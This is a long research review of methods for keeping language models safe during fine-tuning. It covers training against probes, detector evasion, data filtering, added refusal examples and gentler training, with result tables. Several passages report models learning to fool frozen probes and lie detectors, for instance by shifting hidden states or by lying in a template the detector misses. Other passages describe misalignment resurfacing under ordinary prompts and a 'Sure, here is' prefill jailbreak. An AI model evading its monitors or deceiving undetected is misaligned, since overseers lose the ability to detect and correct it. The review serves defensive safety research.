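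Inoculation prompting can fail without any further training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model looked much safer in standard tests, but misaligned answers returned under harmless system prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it produces hidden states closer to those of the training prompt.

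Preventative steering may have the same weakness, because it trains the model to give the bad answers whenever the vector is present. Anyone with the weights can add the vector back, and an ordinary prompt that moves the hidden states the same way could partly recreate the training conditions. A fair test would therefore measure the trait in the model's default state, under many different system prompts, and with some of the vector restored.

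## Can a trained probe guide fine-tuning without being fooled?

BLOCK-EM's protection wore off because the model learned to use other features that led to the same behaviour. A trained probe classifier is more flexible than a fixed list of features. It scores how harmful or dishonest a hidden state looks, and a developer can use that score in training. But the model may then learn to lower the score without behaving any better. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. How likely this is depends on how training uses the score.

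### Gauges, labels and losses

The most cautious use of a probe is as a gauge. Training can include a penalty for moving away from a safe reference model, and make the penalty stronger when the risk looks higher:

L = L_task + λ(r) · D(model, reference)

*Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) adapts the strength of regularisation, λ, to the estimated risk of the current batch, r. λ rises with r, and D measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the reference model. A probe can supply the risk estimate. If training treats r as a constant, no gradient passes through the probe, so no update moves the hidden states just to lower the probe's output. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, its output for a given example can't change.

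However, a gauge that scores the training examples would, like SAFT's filter, flag almost nothing in Alpaca. It would keep λ low during benign fine-tuning, even though the model may still stop refusing harmful requests. A better gauge for benign data might score the model's current answers to a few harmful requests.

A probe can also label training data. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a small model, Gemma-3-1B, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic reply in each set, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. With labels from an ordinary text classifier it fell to 11%, but the same classifier also judged the final replies, which gave those labels an advantage. No gradient passes through the probe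 here either, but the model can still learn to write text that the probe misjudges.

The most direct way to use a probe in fine-tuning is to include its score in the loss. The gradient then passes through the probe into the model's weights and specifies how to change each hidden state to improve the score. This is the strongest signal a probe can give, but also the easiest to exploit.

### Training directly against a probe

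*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, uses probes as the only safety signal. It starts with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has little or no safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the researchers had removed the refusal direction. In a separate experiment, they try to make Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest.

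A linear probe gives each token of an answer the score z = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state and a positive score means harmful. At each step the model writes its own answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and training minimises

L = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL(original ‖ current)

The average is over the tokens of those answers. This first part is a hinge loss, which is zero once z is −1 or lower, so training pushes a hidden state only until it is on the harmless side with some margin. The second part, the KL anchor, discourages forgetting by penalising how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions move from the original model's. Some runs use 16 probes at once and add up their hinge losses. The researchers call this set a polytope, after the shape of the region where all 16 probes classify a hidden state as harmless.

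They fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from the BeaverTails dataset. In some runs they then froze the probes. In others they passed the same 1,500 texts through the current model after every weight update and adjusted the probes to the new hidden states. In a third set of runs they replaced the probes after each update with new ones fitted from scratch.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models stayed harmful, averaging above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). The table gives scores on 40 other harmful requests, asked directly and with a "prefill" that starts the model's answer with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide:". For each run, the researchers picked the safest checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the original model's scores on general tests.

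| Training | Mistral, direct | Mistral, prefill | Llama, direct | Llama, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Frozen polytope | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Updated probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Probe refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
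| Polytope refitted from scratch | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Refitting makes a large difference in every column. The smaller differences between kinds of refitting, or between one probe and sixteen, are much less reliable. When the researchers rescored the same Llama checkpoints on the same 40 direct requests, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for the updated probe and from 0.22 to 0.38 for the polytope refitted from scratch.

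The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09 on direct requests but 0.59 with the prefill. That fits Qi and colleagues' view that ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. The models trained with updated probes withstood the prefill much better, possibly because the hinge loss applies to every token of the answer. After a further attempt to remove the refusal direction, their scores changed by between −0.03 and 0.07, while the ordinary Llama's rose from 0.09 to 0.76.

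The researchers also report good resistance to GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string to the request, but this is weak evidence for the defence because GCG made the untrained models less harmful. It lowered Llama's score from 0.76 to 0.34 and Mistral's from 0.73 to 0.52.

### Why a frozen probe fails

A model can satisfy a frozen probe by shifting all its hidden states. Suppose the probe's score is z = h₁ − 1, where h₁ is the first entry of the hidden state. Harmful answers have h₁ = 3, so z is 2 and the hinge loss is 3. Harmless answers have h₁ = −1, so z is −2 and the loss is zero. Suppose training then lowers h₁ by 3 for every answer, and the next layer adds the 3 back. Harmful answers now have h₁ = 0 and z = −1, so their loss is zero, even though the model writes exactly the same words as before.

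In the frozen runs on Llama, the hidden states of the harmful and harmless groups moved together across the probe's boundary and stayed as easy to tell apart as before. ProCon's penalty would resist such a shift, at least on its training answers.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a more general account. It proves that, under mild conditions, two language models with identical output scores have final hidden states related by an invertible affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the space. Training can apply such a map and cancel it in the output weights without changing the model's answers, but a fixed probe's scores may then take almost any value. A probe adjusted to match the map gives the same scores as before. The proof covers only the last layer, whereas the harmfulness probes read layer 19, but later layers can undo at least a simple shift in much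 the same way.

In the example, refitting the probe after the shift gives z = h₁ + 2, so the harmful answers score 2 again and the loss returns to 3. Another shift would lower the loss only until the next refit, because the hidden states of the 1,500 labelled texts would shift too. The loss stays lower only if the model's own answers produce hidden states more like those of the harmless texts, for example because the answers are themselves harmless. In the real runs, the probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees as they were refitted to the changing model.

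But a model could also write harmful answers that look unlike anything in BeaverTails, and refitting the probe on the same 1,500 texts would never correct it. That doesn't seem to have happened here, but the runs lasted only 50 updates, which gave the models little time to develop such answers.

Refitting the linear probe re-estimates the protection as the model changes, like SAP's recomputation at every step. It takes a fair amount of computation, because the probe needs 2,000 fitting steps after each model update, although these steps are small.

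### What the models do instead of refusing

The models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. In other answers, the models promised a harmful program but supplied code that didn't do what they had promised. A large share of the answers were broken, especially Mistral's. One list that was meant to explain how to fake customer reviews contained only the numbers from 1 to 61.

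Such answers count as safe because they contain nothing useful to a criminal, but they are still bad answers. A clear refusal tells people that the model won't help, and someone thinking about suicide needs a sensible reply. The loss doesn't distinguish a good refusal from gibberish, since both can have hidden states that look harmless. The KL anchor doesn't help because it applies only to ordinary instructions.

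The test for excessive caution has a related weakness. None of the probe-trained models refused more than 6% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous. But these models can also avoid a question without refusing, and a count of refusals may miss this, for example if a model answers a question about killing a computer process with a recipe.

A second signal could fix some of this. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model to correct or retract its own made-up facts, with probes used to decide whether each attempt succeeded. They multiply the reward by a language model's rating of other qualities, so an answer can't earn much by scoring well on the probe alone. Their system reduced hallucinations by 58%, which includes the effect of both training and best-of-32 sampling (picking the best of 32 candidates).

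The honesty experiment produced much better answers on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Qwen3-14B stuck to its stated belief in 47% of cases before training. Afterwards it did so in 63% of cases with one linear probe, 70% with a non-linear polytope and 75% with a linear polytope, with no loss on the general tests. With only 100 prompts, the gain from the single probe is a little over two standard errors, and the gain from the linear polytope is about four. All three gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the best checkpoint of each run.

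Some of the gain also comes from the trained model doing less of what the user asked. When told to write a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original Qwen invented documents and whistleblowers, while the trained model wrote instead that the animal was real. Most people would prefer the second answer, but the same behaviour would frustrate a novelist or a debating coach.

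### Does a probe preserve safety while a model learns a task?

These experiments added safety to models that lacked it. None of them used a probe to preserve existing safety while the model learned a task, which is the purpose of SAP. The new safety was also fragile. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* then fine-tuned the finished Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, for just 75 updates and with no probe. The harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 for the model trained with an updated polytope, and from 0.08 to 0.91 for the model whose probe had been refitted from scratch. The score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed, going from 0.11 to 0.12.

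The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that further training overrides the small LoRA update that made these models safe. The underlying model had lost its refusal direction before probe training began, so the models had no other safeguard. Starting from a normal chat model might work better. These models resisted prefills and removal of the refusal direction but not benign fine-tuning, even though resistance to each is supposed to show that safety goes deep.

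Wehner and Fritz come closest to testing preservation. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic comments, as a developer might do with an unfiltered scrape of social media, and added a penalty from a frozen probe:

L = L_task + λ · p(toxic)

The probe computes the probability p from the hidden states, averaged over the training text. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. On 100 test prompts, a three-point difference is less than half a standard error, so the penalty could easily have had no effect. Making λ up to 1,000 times larger didn't steadily improve the result.

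It makes sense that the penalty fails here, because the task loss trains the model to predict toxic words while the penalty trains it to have non-toxic hidden states as it does so. The easiest way to satisfy both is to represent toxicity where the probe doesn't measure it. After this training, the original probe was slightly worse at detecting toxicity, but a new probe worked as well as the original had before.

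Benign fine-tuning would cause the opposite problem, because the hidden states for an Alpaca answer already look harmless, so a hinge loss on them would be zero and have no effect on training. A useful version would have to mix harmful requests into the task data, let the model answer them, and apply a regularly refitted probe to those answers. This method should be compared with simply adding refusals to the data, which requires neither a probe nor generated answers.

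### Fooling a detector with words

A model can also evade a probe without changing its hidden states. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built 65,000 examples that each give a model some facts and a question about them, with one truthful and one deceptive answer to choose from. They fitted a linear lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the others. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These scores represent people who prefer a pleasant lie unless they are warned that it is a lie.

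The detector read the hidden states of the original model throughout, so the model in training could evade it only by changing what it wrote. If the detector catches a share q of lies, a model that lies at random earns on average

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

which is better than the 1 point for honesty only if q is below one third. With a detector that catches 70% of lies, random lying would earn −0.1. Yet after reinforcement learning, models lied in more than 85% of their answers once q fell below about 0.75. They had evidently learned which lies the detector misses, and the detector used in training did indeed miss nearly all of theirs.

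DPO gave much better results from the same labels, with deception rates below 25% at realistic values of q. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to exploration. In reinforcement learning, the model tries several answers to each question and learns which ones get past the detector, while DPO learns only from one fixed pair. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model also helped, bringing the deception rate down towards zero when q was near 0.7. With a very weak penalty, the model's answers collapsed into a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and fooled the detector almost every time.

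They advise using detectors that catch over 90% of lies, algorithms that explore little, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training. Most fine-tuning already explores little, because SFT trains on fixed answers. The Zurich and Tübingen method explores more, because the model writes new answers at every step, which makes it more surprising that updated probes worked as well as they did.

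### Should developers train on interpretability signals at all?

In his March 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers should not train models against interpretability tools. Developers want to use probes and similar tools to check whether a model is deceiving them. If they train against those tools, the model may learn to hide its misbehaviour from the tools without becoming any safer. This would be worse than an ordinary failed defence because developers would be less able to detect the failure.

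Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that the subject should not be off limits. Nanda doesn't know whether using such signals in the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it could plausibly help a great deal and that it would be a mistake not to find out. Nanda also argues that there is no immediate danger, because model internals would be very awkward to fit into the systems that leading companies use for training. Supporters also argue that if a model has to deceive clumsily before it can deceive skilfully, a probe used early enough might stop it at the clumsy stage.

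There is good evidence that models can learn to evade probes during training. Wehner and Fritz cite Bailey and colleagues, who showed that models can learn to disguise their hidden states to get past defences that monitor them. They also cite Gupta and Jenner (2025), who found that reinforcement learning can defeat standard linear probes but that some designs, such as probes that take the highest score over all tokens, hold up better. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), like Cundy and Gleave, found that the result depends on the detector, the training algorithm and the regularisation. These findings are a reason to be careful when training with probes, but not to ban it outright, because the same studies include conditions in which training made models more honest.

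Better behaviour after fine-tuning does not show that probes can still monitor the model. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers fitted new linear probes to their finished models and measured the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. For harmfulness, it was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 or 0.99. They conclude that training against probes need not undermine later monitoring. In Wehner and Fritz's DPO experiment, new probes worked better after training with probe labels (0.926) than after training with the text classifier's labels (0.770), though each figure comes from a single run.

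These results are encouraging but limited. New probes did just as well on the models that had evaded a frozen probe, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90 for a single linear probe. A high AUROC therefore shows that the information is still in the model, not that the model has become safer. The harmfulness test uses ready-made BeaverTails answers, so it shows that a probe can recognise harmful text that the model reads, but an auditor would want to recognise harmful intentions behind innocent-looking text that the model writes. On MASK, where the gains in honesty appeared, a new probe's AUROC was only 0.73 on the original Qwen and 0.69 to 0.72 on the trained versions, which is too weak to rely on.

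A developer who trains on one probe should therefore keep others out of training, and afterwards fit new ones to labelled examples of the model's own behaviour. However, separate probes are not fully independent. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes on different samples and found an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.25, so an update that fools one probe will probably affect the others to some extent.

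### Does SAP face the same risk?

SAP doesn't train against a fixed detector. Its contrastive safety loss depends only on how probable the current model finds certain safe and harmful answers. If training shifts the hidden states and a later layer shifts them back, the probabilities stay the same and so does the loss. The trick that defeats a frozen probe therefore gains nothing against SAP. (A version with a trained probe, such as *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* describes, could be open to it.)

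A model could still fool SAP, as it might fool a detector, by changing its wording. It could make the harmful answers in the 50 fixed pairs less likely while still answering the same requests in other words. Training puts little pressure on the model to do this, because SAP uses the contrastive loss only to choose a small perturbation. In Wu and colleagues' tests, harmful scores also fell on 1,000 requests, far more than the 50 pairs could cover, so the models must have learned something more general.

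Longer training might change that, which would be easy to check with a second set of 50 pairs that SAP never uses. If the contrastive loss fell much further on the pairs SAP uses than on the second set, SAP would be fitting its own examples. The same experiment could test whether SAP interferes with monitoring, by comparing how a harmfulness probe fitted before training and a newly fitted one perform on the finished model. SAP changes the inputs to many layers during training, so the old probe may well need at least a new threshold.

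## Do data selection, safety examples and gentler training do as well?

SAP makes each training step take about 2.5 times as long and requires control of the training run. A developer could instead remove the training examples that most damage safety, add examples of refusals, or change the weights more slowly. These methods are simpler, and some need only the training data.

### Removing the worst examples

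Content filters remove almost nothing from a dataset like Alpaca, so several methods instead score each example by its effect on the model's hidden states or weights.

SAFT, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2024, finds the direction v along which the hidden states of the training examples vary most. It gives example i the score

score(i) = (v · (hᵢ − h̄))²

where hᵢ is the example's hidden state and h̄ is the average over the dataset. Training then leaves out the examples with the highest scores. This works if harmful examples account for most of the variation, as they may in a poisoned dataset. In a clean one, v may reflect topic or length, and the filter then discards useful examples. That may be why SAFT did so little for Wu and colleagues on clean Alpaca.

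LARF, the method in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), scores training examples by comparing them with examples labelled safe or unsafe. To choose a layer, it scales each layer's weights in turn and picks the layer where this most changes the number of refusals on a set of requests that models tend to refuse needlessly. It then averages the safe examples' hidden states at that layer, does the same for the unsafe ones, and compares each training example's hidden state with the two averages.

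Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, start from an observation that agrees with Cao and colleagues' results: after benign fine-tuning, Llama 3 still separates harmful requests from harmless ones but has become more compliant. They take 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtract the average hidden state over the refusals from the average over the harmful answers. The result is a compliance direction v. An example's score is

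score = v · (h_training answer − h_model's own answer)

If the model's own answer has a projection of 0.4 on v and the training answer has a projection of 2.1, the score is 1.7. Generating the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so in practice DataShield replaces that answer's hidden state with the one at the end of the prompt. It uses the layer where v best separates compliance from refusal.

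The scores predict which examples damage safety. On DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, the original Llama 3 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.8%. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the highest scores raised the ASR to 91%, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 with the lowest scores lowered it to 2%.

A developer who needs most of the data can't train on such extremes. In a more realistic test, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the 20% with the highest scores and trained on the rest. The table shows the ASR on DirectHarm4, with their results for a random 1,000 examples in the last column.

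| Model and data | Before | No filter | LARF | DataShield | Random 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 39.5% | 32.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 50.3% | 47.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 26.8% | 26.3% |
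| Qwen 2.5, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 52.3% | 51.3% | 26.8% |

Filtering helps all six models, but it brings only one close to its original level of safety. In five cases, training on 1,000 random examples left the model at least as safe as training on 8,000 filtered ones. Both runs made three passes over their data, so the smaller run involved far fewer weight updates. Developers who can manage with less data may therefore get as much protection from training on a small random sample as from filtering.

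On all three of the paper's benchmarks, the results for Qwen trained on unfiltered Dolly match those for Llama 3 with another filter, so at least one of these rows was probably copied by mistake.

Filtering also changes what the model learns. Much of the high-risk part of Dolly was brainstorming and open questions, which had longer answers, while the low-risk part was mostly classification and questions about a supplied text. A company training a conversational assistant might therefore lose the examples it wanted, and the paper reports no task scores that would show whether filtering hurts performance. But not all the high-risk examples are harmless; one explains how to fake a fever to stay home from school.

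#### Scoring examples by their weight updates

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, score examples by the weight updates they cause. They fine-tune one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on safety preferences, and subtract the starting weights from each. This gives a danger direction and a safety direction. For each training example they compute the update from a single training step and score it by

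cos(update, danger) − cos(update, safety)

summed over the trained matrices. They show that, to a first approximation, an inner product of this kind measures how much more probable the example's answer has become in the fine-tuned copy. A high score therefore means, roughly, that the answer suits the harmful copy better than the safe one.

They also tracked Qwen3-8B through fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Most of this drift came early, when the model's safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4. The rating then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. A model that still looks safe after a short run may therefore be close to losing its refusals.

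The danger direction serves much the same purpose as SAP's harmful-critical direction, except that Wang, Zhang and colleagues compute it once and use it to rank data. They report that the scores transfer to other model families and from LoRA to full fine-tuning. If so, a customer of a closed fine-tuning service could score the data on an open model before uploading it.

Two other methods avoid having to keep or discard each example whole. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights examples so that the dataset as a whole moves closer to a safe reference set and further from a harmful one. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* uses a moderation model to rate each answer segment by segment, so that training can reinforce the safe parts and suppress the rest.

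#### Harmless data that still do damage

*Safety Offset Learning* shows that the content of training data can reveal little about its effect on safety. It fine-tuned three models on harmless requests with harmless answers, and the moderation model Llama Guard flagged none of the examples. The table shows average harmfulness on AdvBench, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5.

| Model | Ordinary Alpaca data | Harmless data that weaken refusal | Openly harmful data |
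|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The damage came from training each model to answer where it would otherwise have tended to refuse. Whether an example does this depends on the model as well as the text, so any filter based only on the text may miss it. Mixing in ordinary data weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it. The trained Llama-3.1-8B refused ordinary instructions about as often as before, so everyday use wouldn't reveal the problem either.

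DataShield's full score might catch such examples, because it compares the training answer with the one the model would have given. The faster version doesn't generate the model's own answer, so it seems less likely to catch them. *Safety Offset Learning* reports no test of either version. A filter that caught these examples would also hinder legitimate training to reduce needless refusals.

### Adding safety examples

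In Wu and colleagues' tests, SafeInstr, which made safe answers about 3% of the training set, gave most of SAP's benefit and still worked well when the data was poisoned. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reported that a few safety examples could make a model much safer without making it less useful. More recent results depend heavily on which examples the developer adds.

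The natural choice would be the model's original safety data, but companies rarely publish it. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model write a substitute. (The name stands for Generative Replay for Safety Alignment Preservation, and the method has nothing to do with Safety-Aware Probing.) It works as follows:

1. Prompt the model to write requests on safety topics, and discard duplicates, irrelevant requests and unusually predictable or garbled ones.
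2. Have the model answer the requests, and use a moderation model to flag unsafe answers.
3. Rewrite the flagged answers as safe ones and keep them.
4. Make these examples 10% of the training set. Half should be rewritten answers, if there are enough.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks, including maths and medical exam questions. They compared GR-SAP with fine-tuning without safety examples and fine-tuning with 10% safety examples from two public datasets, AEGIS and BeaverTails. The harmful scores (HS) are averages over the five tasks and four sets of test requests.

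| Model | HS, none added | HS, GR-SAP | HS, AEGIS | HS, BeaverTails | Task accuracy, none added | Task accuracy, GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3 | 6.3% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 16.4% | 10.7% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| Mistral | 45.5% | 13.7% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 60.6% | 57.4% |

GR-SAP made every model safer, and only Mistral clearly lost accuracy. BeaverTails made three of the four models much worse. Adding a public safety dataset without checking its answers could therefore do more harm than the fine-tuning itself.

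Llama 3's improvement came almost entirely from rewriting its unsafe answers. Replaying the model's own answers unchanged gave a harmful score of 5.9%, barely below the 6.3% with no safety examples. Dropping the unsafe answers lowered the score to 5.0%, and rewriting them lowered it to 0.6%. Like SAP, GR-SAP also made Llama 3 safer than it was before fine-tuning, so part of its effect is new safety training.

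Adding more was not always better. Fang and colleagues draw on Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, who analyse how much safety a model can keep while it learns a task. If safety examples make up a share r of the data, their relative weight is

λ = r / (1 − r)

and the bound on lost safety includes a term that shrinks as 1/λ. Raising r from 10% to 30% raises λ from 0.11 to 0.43 and should tighten the bound. Yet after Llama 3 trained on maths problems, its harmful score on one set of jailbreaks rose from 0.9% to 8.1% when r went from 10% to 30%.

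Fang and colleagues attribute this to noise from the extra data. A shortage of rewritten answers could also explain it, because usually fewer than 10% of the model's own answers were unsafe. A larger mix may therefore have contained a smaller proportion of the examples that helped most.

If training uses only the average loss on safety examples, large gains on some requests can hide failures on others, even when the examples are well chosen. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) instead limits how often the model may become less safe.

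### Gentler training

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the damage that benign data does to safety comes from poor training settings. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, varying the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before changing the weights. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation all kept the model safer. They trained the gentler runs for more passes over the data to make up for slower learning.

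The best settings cut the ASR from 16.0% to 4.6%, a difference of about six standard errors on the 520 test requests. The table compares these settings with other remedies. Replay works much like SafeInstr, and A-GEM is an older form of gradient surgery that relies on stored safety examples. MT-Bench rates how well a model follows instructions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Method | Uses safety examples | ASR, Dolly | MT-Bench, Dolly | ASR, Alpaca | MT-Bench, Alpaca |
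|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | no | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| L2 penalty | no | 14.4% | 3.81 | 18.5% | 4.13 |
| Replay | yes | 4.8% | 4.30 | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| Best settings | no | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| A-GEM | yes | 0.6% | 3.81 | 2.3% | 4.16 |
| Weight averaging | no | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |

Good training settings alone did about as well as replay, without any safety data. A-GEM was the safest method, but it and the L2 penalty, a standard way of keeping weights or weight changes small, reduced usefulness the most. The penalty hardly improved safety, which is surprising if the size of the weight change is what matters. Kim and colleagues did find that models whose weights had moved further tended to be less safe, so perhaps they set the penalty badly.

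The dataset and training method also mattered. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, left Llama 2 with an ASR of 0% even without special settings. On Dolly, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA lowered the ASR to 3.7%, slightly lower than with the best settings.

#### How weight averaging works

Kim and colleagues also propose keeping an exponential moving average of the weights. After each training step t, they update it by

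average_t = η · average_{t−1} + (1 − η) · weights_t

starting from the original model. A larger η gives more weight to the past. The idea is that the average retains some of the original model's safety while it follows the training. With η at 0.25, the ASR after training on Dolly was 2.7%. With η at 0.4 it was 0%, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29.

The formula doesn't explain these results. The original model's share of the average after t steps is ηᵗ, which is only 0.1% after five steps when η is 0.25. Kim and colleagues use a batch size of eight, so one pass over Dolly takes about 1,800 steps. The final average should be almost identical to the final weights and no safer. If each step instead starts from the average, the formula is equivalent to lowering the learning rate by a quarter. The code may do something else, such as mixing in the original weights at every step.

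Another experiment supports that simpler idea. After training, Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of the fine-tuned and original models, which anyone with both sets of weights can do in minutes. They report an ASR below 3% with little loss of usefulness.

However, a model can score well on both measures just by staying close to the original. Llama-2-7B-Chat could already refuse and follow instructions before fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca, so a model that learned almost nothing from them would still look safe and useful. These tests therefore don't show how well weight averaging works when a company needs to teach a model a new skill. Measuring accuracy on maths or medical questions before and after fine-tuning would be a better test.

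Weight averaging makes jailbreaks less effective, but models trained with it are still easy to manipulate. Its attack success rate (ASR) on plain AdvBench requests was about 3% or less for Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3, but on the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak it was 37%, 71% and 49%. With ordinary training settings, the WildJailbreak rates were 58%, 83% and 80%.

### How they compare with SAP

The following table compares the main remedies. For poisoned data, it shows how much Llama-2's harmful score rose in Wu and colleagues' tests when 25% of the data was harmful. With plain SFT, the score rose 14.3 points.

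| Method | Safety data needed | Extra computing | Access needed | Effect on the task | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFT | none | one scoring pass | data, hidden states | slightly worse | 6.5 points |
| DataShield | 100 requests, two answers each | 30 minutes per 10,000 examples | data, hidden states | not reported | not tested |
| SafeInstr | about 60 safe answers | almost none | data | almost none | 3.3 points |
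| GR-SAP | none from outside | writing and checking examples | data | small, except for Mistral | not tested |
| Best settings | none | a search over settings | training settings | mixed | no harmful examples tested |
| Weight averaging | none | very little | weights | unclear for new skills | no harmful examples tested |
| SAP | 50 requests, two answers each | 2.5 times as long per step | whole training run | almost none | 6.5 points |

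Only SAFT and SafeInstr have been compared directly with SAP, in Wu and colleagues' own experiments. SAP had lower harmful scores than both, and it worked well combined with SafeInstr. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the small Qwen3-0.6B, the harmful scores were 25.5% for SAP, 28.6% for SafeInstr, 30.8% for SAFT and 39.8% for SFT. SAP's lead over SafeInstr there is about one and a half standard errors. SAP does not seem to have been compared directly with LARF, DataShield, GR-SAP or weight averaging, and their published scores come from different tests.

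Data filtering may not save much time over SAP. For 10,000 examples, SAP would add about twelve minutes to each training pass at the speed Wu and colleagues measured on Llama-2. DataShield took 30 minutes to score that many examples and LARF took ten, both on different hardware and with a slightly larger model. But a filter scores the data only once, no matter how many passes the training makes.

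Wu and colleagues also compared the methods over equal training time, with five passes for SAP and fifteen for the others. SAP still had better harmful scores and task results. But the time that a simpler method such as SafeInstr saves would be better spent writing and checking more refusals than running ten more passes over the same 2,000 examples. More safety data also helped SAP, whose average harmful score fell by about 1.5 points when it used the combined pairs from three samples of 50.

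Gentler training can slow the loss of safety, but it includes no safety data from which the model could learn new refusals. SAP left Llama-2 safer than it was before fine-tuning. Better settings for SFT would probably only have kept the model's harmful score near its starting level. That is enough for a developer who only wants to preserve the original model's behaviour.

Gentler training is also unlikely to work well against poisoned data, because a lower learning rate slows the learning of harmful and useful examples alike. Kim and colleagues tested the ten "Absolutely Obedient Agent" conversations, and their best settings and weight averaging both reduced the ASR from 45.8% to 0%. However, those conversations contain no harmful answers, and the model may have learned very little from so few examples under gentle training.

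The most useful missing comparison is between SAP and SFT that combines a lower learning rate with about 60 checked refusals. Wu and colleagues varied the learning rate for SAP but not for plain SFT, and Kim and colleagues report no run that combines their best settings with replay. The two remedies work in different ways, so together they might match SAP without changing the hidden states.

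## How far can the safety scores be trusted?

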